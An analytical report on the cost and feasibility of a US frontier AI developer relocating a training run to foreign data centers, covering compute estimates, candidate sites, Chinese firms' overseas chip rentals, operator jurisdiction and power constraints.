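# The cost and feasibility of moving a frontier AI training run to a foreign data center

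## What it means to move a training run

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. A company makes one in a training run, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Most of the leading developers are American, and the United States has more large AI data centers than any other country, according to *Data centers*, a survey by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI.

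Some of the rules being discussed for frontier AI developers are training-stage rules, legal duties that apply during training, before anyone outside the company uses the model. A common reply is that a developer can train abroad instead. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means shifting an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, argues that governments have to weigh the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which each country goes its own way, and that the pressure may push countries with similar interests to regulate as a club. How much weight arbitrage deserves depends on whether a developer could actually move its training abroad, which depends mostly on chips, electricity, money and permission.

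### Inside a training run

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Developers track its progress by the loss, a measure of how far its predictions miss. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the developer Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this second stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and honest assistant.

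Pretraining and reinforcement learning use hardware differently. Pretraining is close to one giant calculation in which the chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so developers use a cluster, a large group of chips networked closely enough to train one model together. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time generating answers, and chips run further below their peak speed during this work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak in pretraining and much less in reinforcement learning.

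A training run's size is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that an iPhone 12 would need more than 60,000 years to do the same computation.

Cluster capacity is commonly measured in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts this at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in the more precise 16-bit format. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier runs now use 8-bit arithmetic. A chip from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation is worth about 2.5 H100e.

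Electricity is the other limit. IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. According to Epoch AI, the whole facility needs 20 to 50% more. The amount of computing each megawatt supports depends on the chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, gets about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws more power in total but gets about 790 per megawatt. A data center's size in megawatts is therefore only a rough guide to what could be trained there.

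### The reference run

Take as a reference run 253,000 H100e on 200 MW of IT power for 100 days. The size follows the 200 MW first phase of Stargate UAE, a data center project in Abu Dhabi, and it comes to about 100,000 Blackwell chips. Suppose the chips reach 30% of their peak speed on average, a share that engineers call utilisation. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run performs

253,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.30 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

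in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic the same machines would do half as much in the same time, about 6.5 × 10²⁶.

Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. At 15%, the bottom of Denain and Wu's range for pretraining, the 8-bit total also drops to 6.5 × 10²⁶. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) uses 40% for pretraining, which would raise the total to 1.7 × 10²⁷. A run with a long reinforcement learning stage would have lower utilisation, and so a lower total, than one that is nearly all pretraining.

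The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The reference run is 2.6 times that size in 8-bit arithmetic and 1.3 times in 16-bit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appears to have been larger than Grok 4. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times figure from October 2026 of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for the model. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 Blackwell chips, nearly the same number and type of chips as the reference cluster. At 30% utilisation, such a cluster would perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 77 days.

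Nesov, writing on the forum LessWrong, had reached a similar figure by a different method. He guessed that the largest models of 2026 were trained for three months on 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an outsider's informal estimate, but it is within about a third of the press figures. The reference run is about as big as the largest runs of 2026.

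Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of plans to bring 400,000 chips online for the successor to GPT-6 Astra. A developer arranging a foreign cluster now, for use in a year or two, would therefore want capacity for a run several times larger than the reference run.

However, many frontier training runs may be much smaller than the reference run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports, based on Kaplan's article, that most of Anthropic's frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Nesov replied that the claim covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the very largest may have used more. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a thirteenth the size of the reference run, and about 20,000 H100e could complete it in 100 days on roughly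 16 MW. If models trained at that scale stay close to the frontier, training abroad would be much more feasible than the reference run suggests, because far more sites could host it.

A developer can also use a smaller cluster by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about 8.6 months (with a range of 6 to 14) don't make economic sense, because the developer would do better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Spread over 8.6 months, the reference run needs only about 97,000 H100e and 76 MW, but the model arrives more than five months later, in an industry where methods quickly become outdated.

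### Renting, building and relocating

People use "moving a run abroad" for undertakings of very different weight.

The lightest way to move a training run is to rent capacity in a foreign data center for that run alone. Much of the industry already rents its hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and lease the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The engineers would not have to travel. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that the location of a machine does not determine who uses it, because customers use so many of them remotely. Signal delay between user and data center also matters much less for training a language model than for, say, a self-driving car, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The chips inside the cluster still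 have to sit close together. A foreign rental would be much like a domestic one, and outsiders might not notice it at once, because developers and cloud companies often keep secret who uses which site.

Building new capacity abroad is a far larger commitment. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power requires about $38 billion of capital, two thirds of it for servers and networking, so 200 MW would cost about $7.6 billion. Getting around a rule once would not justify that expense. The owner has to expect years of use from the site, by this developer or by other customers, and has to decide to build long before the first run starts.

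Relocating the company means moving its legal seat, its management and enough of its researchers that another country becomes its home. A company could do this and keep training its models in Texas, just as an American company could rent chips in Abu Dhabi and remain American. People who warn that regulation will "drive AI abroad" often don't make clear which kind of move they mean, and evidence that a training run is easy to move is only weak evidence that a company is easy to relocate.

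### What stays behind

Moving one training run moves only part of a developer's work. Before a company commits a huge cluster to the final run, which produces the model it releases, it tests ideas at smaller scale, generates synthetic training data and trains models it keeps internal. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who calls such experiments essential because a company wants to know that its methods are right before committing that much compute.

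Denain and Wu estimated how much of AI developers' spending on research and development computing goes to final training runs. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on such computing, and final runs took 9.6% of it. For two much smaller Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public, the shares were 22.6% (MiniMax) and 12.3% (Z.ai). The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of video models; without that family it drops to about 12%. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs' share of the computation performed is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending. Three companies is a small sample, and 2024 data is old for this industry, but final runs took less than a quarter of the spending at all three.

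Serving customers also takes a large share of a company's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between research and development and running its products, and that the company was using about 1.7 million H100e by the end of that year. The reference cluster is about a seventh of that total, and would be a fifth of Anthropic's, which is about 1.2 million. If the final run were in Abu Dhabi, the experiments, the products and most of the staff could stay where they were.

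Renting a foreign data center for a training run is convenient for a developer because little else about the company has to change, but its home government can still easily exercise authority over it.

### Which rules a move escapes

Training abroad lets a developer avoid a rule only if the rule depends on where the training happens. Everyday rules of this kind are not specific to AI. For example, an American data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute, but a developer who trains abroad does not need one. A rule on AI training could work the same way. A country might require data centers on its soil to get a licence before hosting any run above a certain number of FLOP, and this rule would not cover a run abroad.

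Other rules apply to the developer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, imposes duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its definition of such a company does not depend on where the chips are. The reference run exceeds that threshold in both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so renting a cluster abroad would not remove these duties. Relocating the company might, though a company that kept offices and customers in California would have a hard time arguing that it had left.

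Other rules depend on where a model is sold. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they trained it, and sets a threshold for stricter treatment at 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists the models above it). An American developer that trains in the Emirates and sells in Germany has the same obligations under the Act as if it had trained in Texas. Even moving the whole company would not remove those obligations unless it also gave up its European customers. But market-based rules have little effect on a model that its developer keeps for internal use, which is the case that training-stage rules exist to cover.

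The most prominent outline for new American rules comes from a developer. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026) goes through them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same sort of access as employees, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without human involvement), and pacing the frontier as a whole.

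Much of this would still apply to a run moved abroad. An evaluator with an employee's access can read the logs of a run in Abu Dhabi as well as those of a run in Ohio, at least if the company cooperates, and Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in such evaluators voluntarily. Kaplan discusses an idea from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers would each promise not to push pretraining loss and other measurements past agreed limits until they understand and can monitor their models well enough. Such limits could also apply abroad, because a model's loss doesn't depend on where the chips are.

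Whether a developer can avoid the speed limit by moving a run depends heavily on how the limit is drafted. If it restricts large runs in American data centers, a developer can take the run elsewhere. If it restricts how fast an American company may let AI take over its research, sending the final run abroad leaves most of the regulated activity at home, judging by the spending shares above. A legislature can therefore reduce arbitrage considerably by choosing whom the rule binds. Enforcing the rule against a run abroad is harder, and the home government would need some leverage over the company, its chips or its host.

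### The claim as a list of premises

Suppose, then, that the United States adopts a training-stage rule that attaches to the place of training. For "the developer can simply train abroad" to be true of the reference run, the following would have to hold:

1. A cluster of about 253,000 H100e exists outside the United States, and its owner will rent it out for 100 days.
2. Failing that, someone can secure 200 MW of IT power abroad and build a data center on it before the delay does more harm to the developer than the rule would.
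3. Enough advanced chips can reach the site, with an export licence (government permission to send controlled goods to another country) wherever the law requires one.
4. The developer can get its training data to the cluster and the finished weights back.
5. The developer can keep thieves and saboteurs away from the weights while they are abroad.
6. Training there costs little enough extra that avoiding the rule is worth it.
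7. The US government, having made the rule, lets the developer walk around it.

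## Whether large enough clusters exist outside the United States

The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI knows of are all in the United States. Its estimates for late 2026, which it builds from satellite pictures, permits and company statements, are these:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Capacity (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
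| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The reference cluster, at 253,000 H100e, is a third the size of the smallest of these. It would have been the largest in the world in the spring of 2025, since the record for a single site was 200,000 H100e that February and 300,000 in June. Epoch AI finds that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A foreign country therefore needs roughly as much computing capacity to host the reference run as the largest American site had a year and a half ago.

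A cluster of one million H100e is harder to find, but the next round of models could realistically need one. Jensen Huang mentioned 400,000 chips for the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which would equal about a million H100e if they are Blackwell chips. Among known sites, only Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene are that big today.

### How much AI computing is abroad

In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the computing performance recorded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and China had 15%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, also puts the American share of high-performance AI computing at around 75%, and the European Union's at less than 5%. Both papers draw on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide.

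A newer estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and domestic chip production. It puts 72% of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 in the United States as of October 2026 and about 10% in China, including chips made there. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

In September 2026, the 86 sites then in Epoch AI's database held 13.9 million H100e, according to a copy of the data that Globaia (2026) published. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts those sites at 44% of the world's AI computing, which implies a world total of about 32 million H100e. The 18% outside the United States and China would be nearly 6 million. This estimate is rough because it applies a share of several years' shipments to the stock at one moment. Still, the reference cluster would be only 4 or 5% of the computing outside those two countries, and a cluster of a million H100e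 would be less than a fifth.

There is enough hardware abroad in total, but most of it is scattered. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appeared to have less computing power than the single Amazon site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses. Even if a developer rented every big site in Europe and connected them perfectly, it would probably fall short of a million H100 equivalents.

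### The site in Johor

The best candidate abroad is DayOne Nusajaya, a campus in Johor, Malaysia, across the water from Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* estimates 584,000 H100e on 473 MW of IT power, more than twice the reference cluster. It would rank just behind the five American sites in the table by computing capacity, unless Epoch AI has missed other sites.

The estimate is firmer for six of the ten buildings than for the other four. The six looked complete by January 2026, and Epoch AI attributed 282,000 H100e to them. The other four were still unfinished in pictures from the spring. Epoch AI assumed three months to finish construction and three more to install and start up the machines, so it counted these four as operating from 2 October.

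Epoch AI's power estimate for Nusajaya may be too high. DayOne's *Our Markets* advertises 478 MW across its two Johor campuses, Nusajaya and Kempas, while Epoch AI attributes almost as much to Nusajaya alone, even after leaving out three older buildings there. DayOne may instead be counting only buildings with an environmental certificate, or its website may be out of date. Epoch AI believes four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it has overestimated computing capacity by the same factor, the whole campus would still have about 417,000 H100e, enough for the reference run. The first six buildings alone would have about 200,000, slightly too few.

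The other operating foreign sites with published estimates are far smaller. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* gives 51,000 H100e on 42 MW for a site in southern Norway, where the American cloud company CoreWeave owns the chips. Data republished by Globaia list about 46,000 H100e on 41 MW for a site in Melbourne.

China has plenty of power but weaker chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, well under half as many per megawatt as Johor. Epoch AI puts an Alibaba site at Zhangbei, in Hebei province, at only 32,000 H100e on 169 MW, because it assumes the site runs on the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* cautions that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not match their real-world performance, so the estimate for the Huawei site may be too high.

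The list could be missing large sites. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It finds sites mostly through news, company announcements and satellite imagery, and confirms many of them with permit records, which are easier to get in the United States than in many other countries. Chinese sites are especially hard to identify. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September data were Chinese, and attributes this to what open sources can verify.

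A large foreign cluster could exist without appearing in Epoch AI's data, but one that is looking for a customer is less likely to have escaped notice. Epoch AI gives priority to big sites and sets a lower bar for including foreign ones. A 200 MW data center also has cooling units and a substation that are visible in satellite images, and an owner who wants to rent it out has a strong incentive to advertise.

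### Announced, built, networked and free to rent

A developer can train at a foreign site only if the site's backers have announced it, someone has built it, a network joins its chips into one cluster, and the owner is free to rent it to that developer. A headline about a gigawatt campus may establish only the first of these conditions, so it is weak evidence that the developer could train there next spring.

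Large clusters announced in Europe may take years to build. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in hosting its planned AI Gigafactories, large computing clusters for the bloc. That same month, OpenAI's site in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that by December Abilene was running about 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. They expect the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry's leaders built years earlier. In Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, Europe decides in 2026 to triple its 5% share of the world's computing, but even then most of the added capacity arrives in 2030 or 2031.

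Two foreign projects are much further along. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimated that the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi would start operating on 1 December 2026 with 253,000 H100e and 200 MW, the figures used for the reference run. That date has passed, but the estimate is based on a satellite image from November 2025, and Epoch AI still recorded no operating capacity in mid-November 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 265,000 H100e in northern Norway by the end of December.

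The Norwegian site needs only 92 MW, less than half the power of the Abu Dhabi buildings, but that figure depends on a newer and much more efficient generation of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100 MW data center as large but no longer big enough for frontier training. If the Narvik projection is right, a site of that size with the newest chips can be big enough again, at least for a run of the reference size.

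The buildings in Johor may not be networked well enough for the reference run. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. By its figures, the newer buildings at Nusajaya hold roughly 60,000 to 75,000 H100e each, so the run would need at least four of them working as one machine. An owner who planned the campus for a single giant training run would have installed the links. But DayOne is a colocation company, which leases space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own servers, and two tenants in neighbouring buildings have little reason to connect their machines. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips at Nusajaya, so it is hard to say whether the site is one cluster of 584,000 H100e or several much smaller ones. Linking separate sites over long distances might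 get around the problem, but it has its own engineering difficulties.

Renting may be even harder, because tenants usually take this kind of capacity for years. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity being built in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. BeBeez, a financial news site, reports that DayOne has worked with Oracle to serve ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. American companies are competing for space too. Satariano and Wu (2026), in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, describe American and Chinese technology giants investing billions of dollars in Malaysian data centers and straining local resources. A developer that wants a quarter of a million H100e for 100 days would probably have to persuade an existing tenant to give up capacity,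 or sign a contract for far longer than it needs.

Whether a site is available also depends on which developer wants it. Epoch AI names OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE, and Microsoft as the likely user of Narvik. OpenAI might be able to move a run to Abu Dhabi by rearranging its own work. Anthropic or Google would have to get the capacity from a competitor.

### The sites against the two runs

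The next table shows how long each foreign site would take to complete each of the two runs, if the developer could use the whole site and its chips ran as efficiently as in the reference run. The larger run uses one million H100e for 100 days, or about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Site | Status, early December 2026 | H100e | Days for the reference run | Days for the larger run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
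| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | operating, last four buildings by estimate | 584,000 | 43 | 171 |
| Microsoft Narvik, Norway | under construction, due end of 2026 | 265,000 | 95 | 377 |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | due December 2026, start unconfirmed | 253,000 | 100 | 395 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | operating | 81,000 | 312 | 1,235 |
| CoreWeave Norway | operating | 51,000 | 496 | 1,961 |
| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | operating, by estimate | 46,000 | 550 | 2,174 |
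| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | operating | 32,000 | 791 | 3,125 |

Runs longer than about 260 days do not make economic sense. Of the operating sites in the table, only Johor could finish even the reference run within that limit. Narvik and Abu Dhabi could also do so once they open.

No known foreign site has a million H100e. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to pass that mark and reach about two million, with a median estimate of January 2028. Until then, Johor could do the same amount of computation in a little under six months, but only if a network connected all ten buildings and a single customer had the entire campus. I would treat that as a theoretical possibility.

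A developer has several countries to choose from for a smaller run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is apparently the upper limit for most of Anthropic's recent frontier models. The CoreWeave site in Norway could complete such a run in under 40 days, and the Melbourne site in about six weeks. The developer would still have to find a site with spare capacity.

Colossus 2 is 2.5 times as large as the largest foreign site. At the rate the record cluster size has grown, that is a lag of nine or ten months. Frontier runs keep growing too, so a site that is big enough when a developer signs the contract could be too small a year later.

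### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

Some developers already train abroad on a large scale. US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese companies rent them in other countries and use them over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models, according to Tan. People in the data center business told the Chinese magazine Caijing that, as a compromise, many companies train abroad, where the chips are better, and run the finished models at home, where weaker chips are good enough. Caijing's August 2026 article on the growing risks of this practice, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, reports that data center capacity under contract in Johor grew from less than 400 MW at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 GW.

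The individual deals journalists have uncovered vary widely in size. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, or roughly 6,000 H100e. A month later Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips, or about 38,000 H100e.

The biggest one involves ByteDance. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which also relies on the Wall Street Journal, describes ByteDance's plan to use 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. That is about 90,000 H100e, a little over a third of the reference cluster. At 30% utilisation, the chips would perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, close to the compute used to train Grok 4. However, Aolani was operating only about $100 million of hardware when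 the report came out in March 2026, so nearly all of this capacity had yet to arrive.

Tan uses the INF Tech case to question how serious the problem is, since 2,300 chips are enough to adjust a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. The ByteDance plan better shows what a large company can arrange. Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, may have gone further. Its Kimi K3 model came close to the best American models on several tests. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of getting around US export controls by training its models on a cluster of Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. Caijing does not give the cluster's size.

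Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute Chinese companies use remotely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that it could be 670,000 to 9 million H100e, based on the number of chips that American cloud providers own. Even the lower figure is more than twice the reference cluster, but that compute would be spread across many customers and sites.

During 2026 the US government became much less tolerant of these rentals. In January, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would treat remote use of chips as an export, and the bill went to the Senate. In May, Tan described the rentals as perfectly legal, because the export rules still covered shipments of chips and not remote use. In August, according to Caijing, the Commerce Department's export control bureau began to investigate how Chinese companies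 get computing through third countries.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) reports that by November Chinese companies were hurrying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared a scandal around Nvidia would bring new curbs. On 2 December, Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) reported that the three companies were revising their spending plans amid tighter restrictions on remote access to Nvidia's most advanced computing.

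Renting had not fully met Chinese AI companies' need for computing. In July Beijing had allowed them to buy Nvidia's H200, an older chip, and analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) saw this as a temporary way to ease a shortage of computing for training.

### What carries over to an American developer

Engineers in Beijing or Hangzhou can train a competitive model on machines in another country, so it would be practical for engineers in San Francisco too. Landlords, cloud companies and middlemen already have an established business arranging it. In one respect it would be easier for an American developer than for a Chinese one, because the American developer's existing cloud suppliers run many of the foreign sites.

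Chinese developers' foreign deals are a weaker precedent for the scale an American developer would need. The largest deal with a known number of chips is about a third the size of the reference cluster, and it was still mostly a plan when journalists reported it. Chinese developers also had years to build up their capacity abroad, using long contracts that suit a company planning to do most of its training there. An American developer trying to avoid one rule would want a much bigger cluster, much sooner, and for a much shorter time.

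A Chinese developer that rents in Johor gets better chips than it can buy at home, but an American developer already has access to the largest clusters in the world and would be moving to a smaller one. It would move only if the rule at home set it back more than the loss of capacity would.

The most important difference is that ByteDance was getting around a foreign government's rules, while an American developer would be avoiding a rule made by its own government, which also controls the export of the chips. The US government left ByteDance's practice alone for years. Tan suggests this was partly because American companies kept the business, and US officials could still threaten to restrict it and could perhaps see what Chinese developers were doing. A bill to restrict remote access passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, and tighter restrictions came only in 2026. The government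 would have more reason to act quickly if the companies avoiding its rules were American.

The new restrictions could make the move easier for American companies. If Chinese customers have to give up capacity in Malaysia, the owners will need someone else to rent it. The five-to-seven-year contracts would complicate this, and I have no evidence that any large block of chips has become available. But the biggest obstacle in Johor now is that other customers seem to have already rented the capacity, and that could change quickly.

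### Who runs the foreign data centers

Data centers in other countries often have American operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses public information on 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, meaning that they ran the site or provided cloud services from it. These were mostly the larger projects. Weighted by investment, the American share was 48%, and among projects that reportedly involved AI it was 56%. Chinese companies had 5% of the total investment.

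The American share may well be higher than that, because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the investment. US companies account for three quarters of the remaining investment. The data stops in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the sites in the table above existed. It also includes projects that were only planned, covers data centers of every kind, and uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity. I take from this data that American operators are very common abroad, especially at large sites, but I would not put much weight on the exact percentages.

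This matters because a government can claim authority over its own companies wherever they work (the nationality principle), as well as over whatever happens on its territory. Suppose a US rule covers only training on American soil, and a developer moves its run to a cluster in Malaysia that an American cloud company operates. The rule would not cover that run, but Congress could extend it to American operators without Malaysia's agreement. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records of what their customers do, check developers' commitments and enforce regulations. They also point out that a legal claim does not guarantee control. The host country may have a claim of its own, and much depends on whether the company cooperates.

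To be safe from this, a developer would need a non-American operator, which rules out many of the companies with the most experience running very large clusters. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing, by Epoch AI's estimate. American companies have some part in all three foreign sites that are, or soon should be, large enough for the reference run. Microsoft is the likely user at Narvik, where the chips probably belong to Nscale. In Abu Dhabi, the likely owner is the Emirati company G42, with OpenAI as the user. In Johor, the owner of the chips is unknown, but Oracle has been one of DayOne's partners.

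## Power supply and the time it takes to build

If nobody abroad will rent out a large enough cluster, the developer has to build one or pay someone else to. The reference run needs 200 MW for IT equipment, or 240 to 300 MW for the whole site once cooling and other overhead are included. Getting that much electricity to one place often takes longer than putting up the buildings.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100 MW AI data center in ten countries and found that a year's delay hurt an American site more than a doubling of electricity prices. They measure the wait as time to power, the months from project approval to the first running chips, and count a project as approved once it has its major permits and a confirmed source of power. This excludes the time a new project needs to secure those permits and that power, as well as the time to install the rest of the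 cluster after the first chips are running, which may be most of it.

### Finding a site

The developer first needs land, permission to build on it and a plan for power. Companies rarely publish when they started looking, so it is hard to find out how long this takes. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting usually goes on at several sites at once, alongside other planning, and that outside firms often get the permits and then sell the approved site to a technology company. A developer in a hurry could buy an approved site. The French government has identified turnkey sites for large AI data centers.

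Without a prepared site, the early work can take years. Colt, a data center operator, opened a 100 MW site in Mumbai six years after buying the land. An appendix to the paper that reports this figure lists Colt's projects in Mumbai and Chennai at roughly three and a half years each. The two Mumbai figures seem to describe one site with different starting points, since the paper's timelines normally start at a project's announcement or the start of construction. If so, about two and a half years passed between the land purchase and the usual starting point.

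### Connecting to the grid

Most operators want a grid connection, and in many countries the grid has little capacity to spare. Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected waiting times for new data centers from the International Energy Agency and local reporting. The wait is up to ten years in the Netherlands, up to seven in Germany, five to seven in the United Kingdom and under three in Malaysia. It is one to three years in the United States as a whole, but up to seven in Northern Virginia, which already has many data centers.

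New power plants also have to queue for a grid connection. In 2024 the median American generating project above 20 MW waited 30 months for approval of its connection request. It then took another 35 months to start commercial operation, a step that took 11 months in 2007. Grid operators designed the process for a few big plants, and the many smaller wind and solar projects have overwhelmed it.

Power equipment also takes time to arrive. Transformers convert electricity between the high voltages of long-distance lines and the lower voltages that customers use. A large one now takes more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic. Manufacturers make each large transformer to order and are short of skilled workers, so they can't easily catch up with demand. New power lines can take even longer. South Korea's line from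 the east coast to the capital region, originally due in 2019, is eight years behind schedule.

Some of the requests in the queues are speculative or duplicates. Industry insiders say that two thirds of data center requests are dropped when the grid operator asks for money. This gives a government some room to help a project it wants. In the Emirates, officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI infrastructure first. Britain and Australia have plans that could serve as models for fast-tracking projects. Many governments would want to host a relocating frontier developer, so it might wait less than the typical project in the same country.

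### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own electricity, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. This mostly means using gas turbines or large gas engines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that an American operator can get such equipment in one to two years, which often brings the first chips online at least a year sooner. The Colossus site in Tennessee has about 460 MW of turbines, well above what the reference run needs, so gas can power a cluster of this size.

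Turbines are harder to get. GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, has sold its production through 2028, and large turbines take two to three years or more to arrive. Smaller ones arrive sooner but are also getting scarcer. Without the grid as backup, an operator also has to buy spare turbines and often batteries. It needs a reliable gas supply and an air pollution permit. Sites that draw gigawatts are difficult to run on their own turbines, and most operators treat the turbines as a stopgap until they get a grid connection.

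American developers are also deploying on-site power faster than their peers in most other major economies, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without it, American timelines would look more like Germany's. But they estimate 30 months for an American site that waits for the grid and 42 months for the German average, which suggests a smaller effect. Even so, a developer that leaves the United States may lose one of its main ways to build quickly.

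### Construction, chips and the ramp to full capacity

Companies have learned to do the construction fast. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports, from Epoch AI's data, that gigawatt-scale sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI normally allows another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect the network, and longer if the cooling or power supply isn't ready. The chips usually arrive near the end, so a developer could wait for an export licence during construction.

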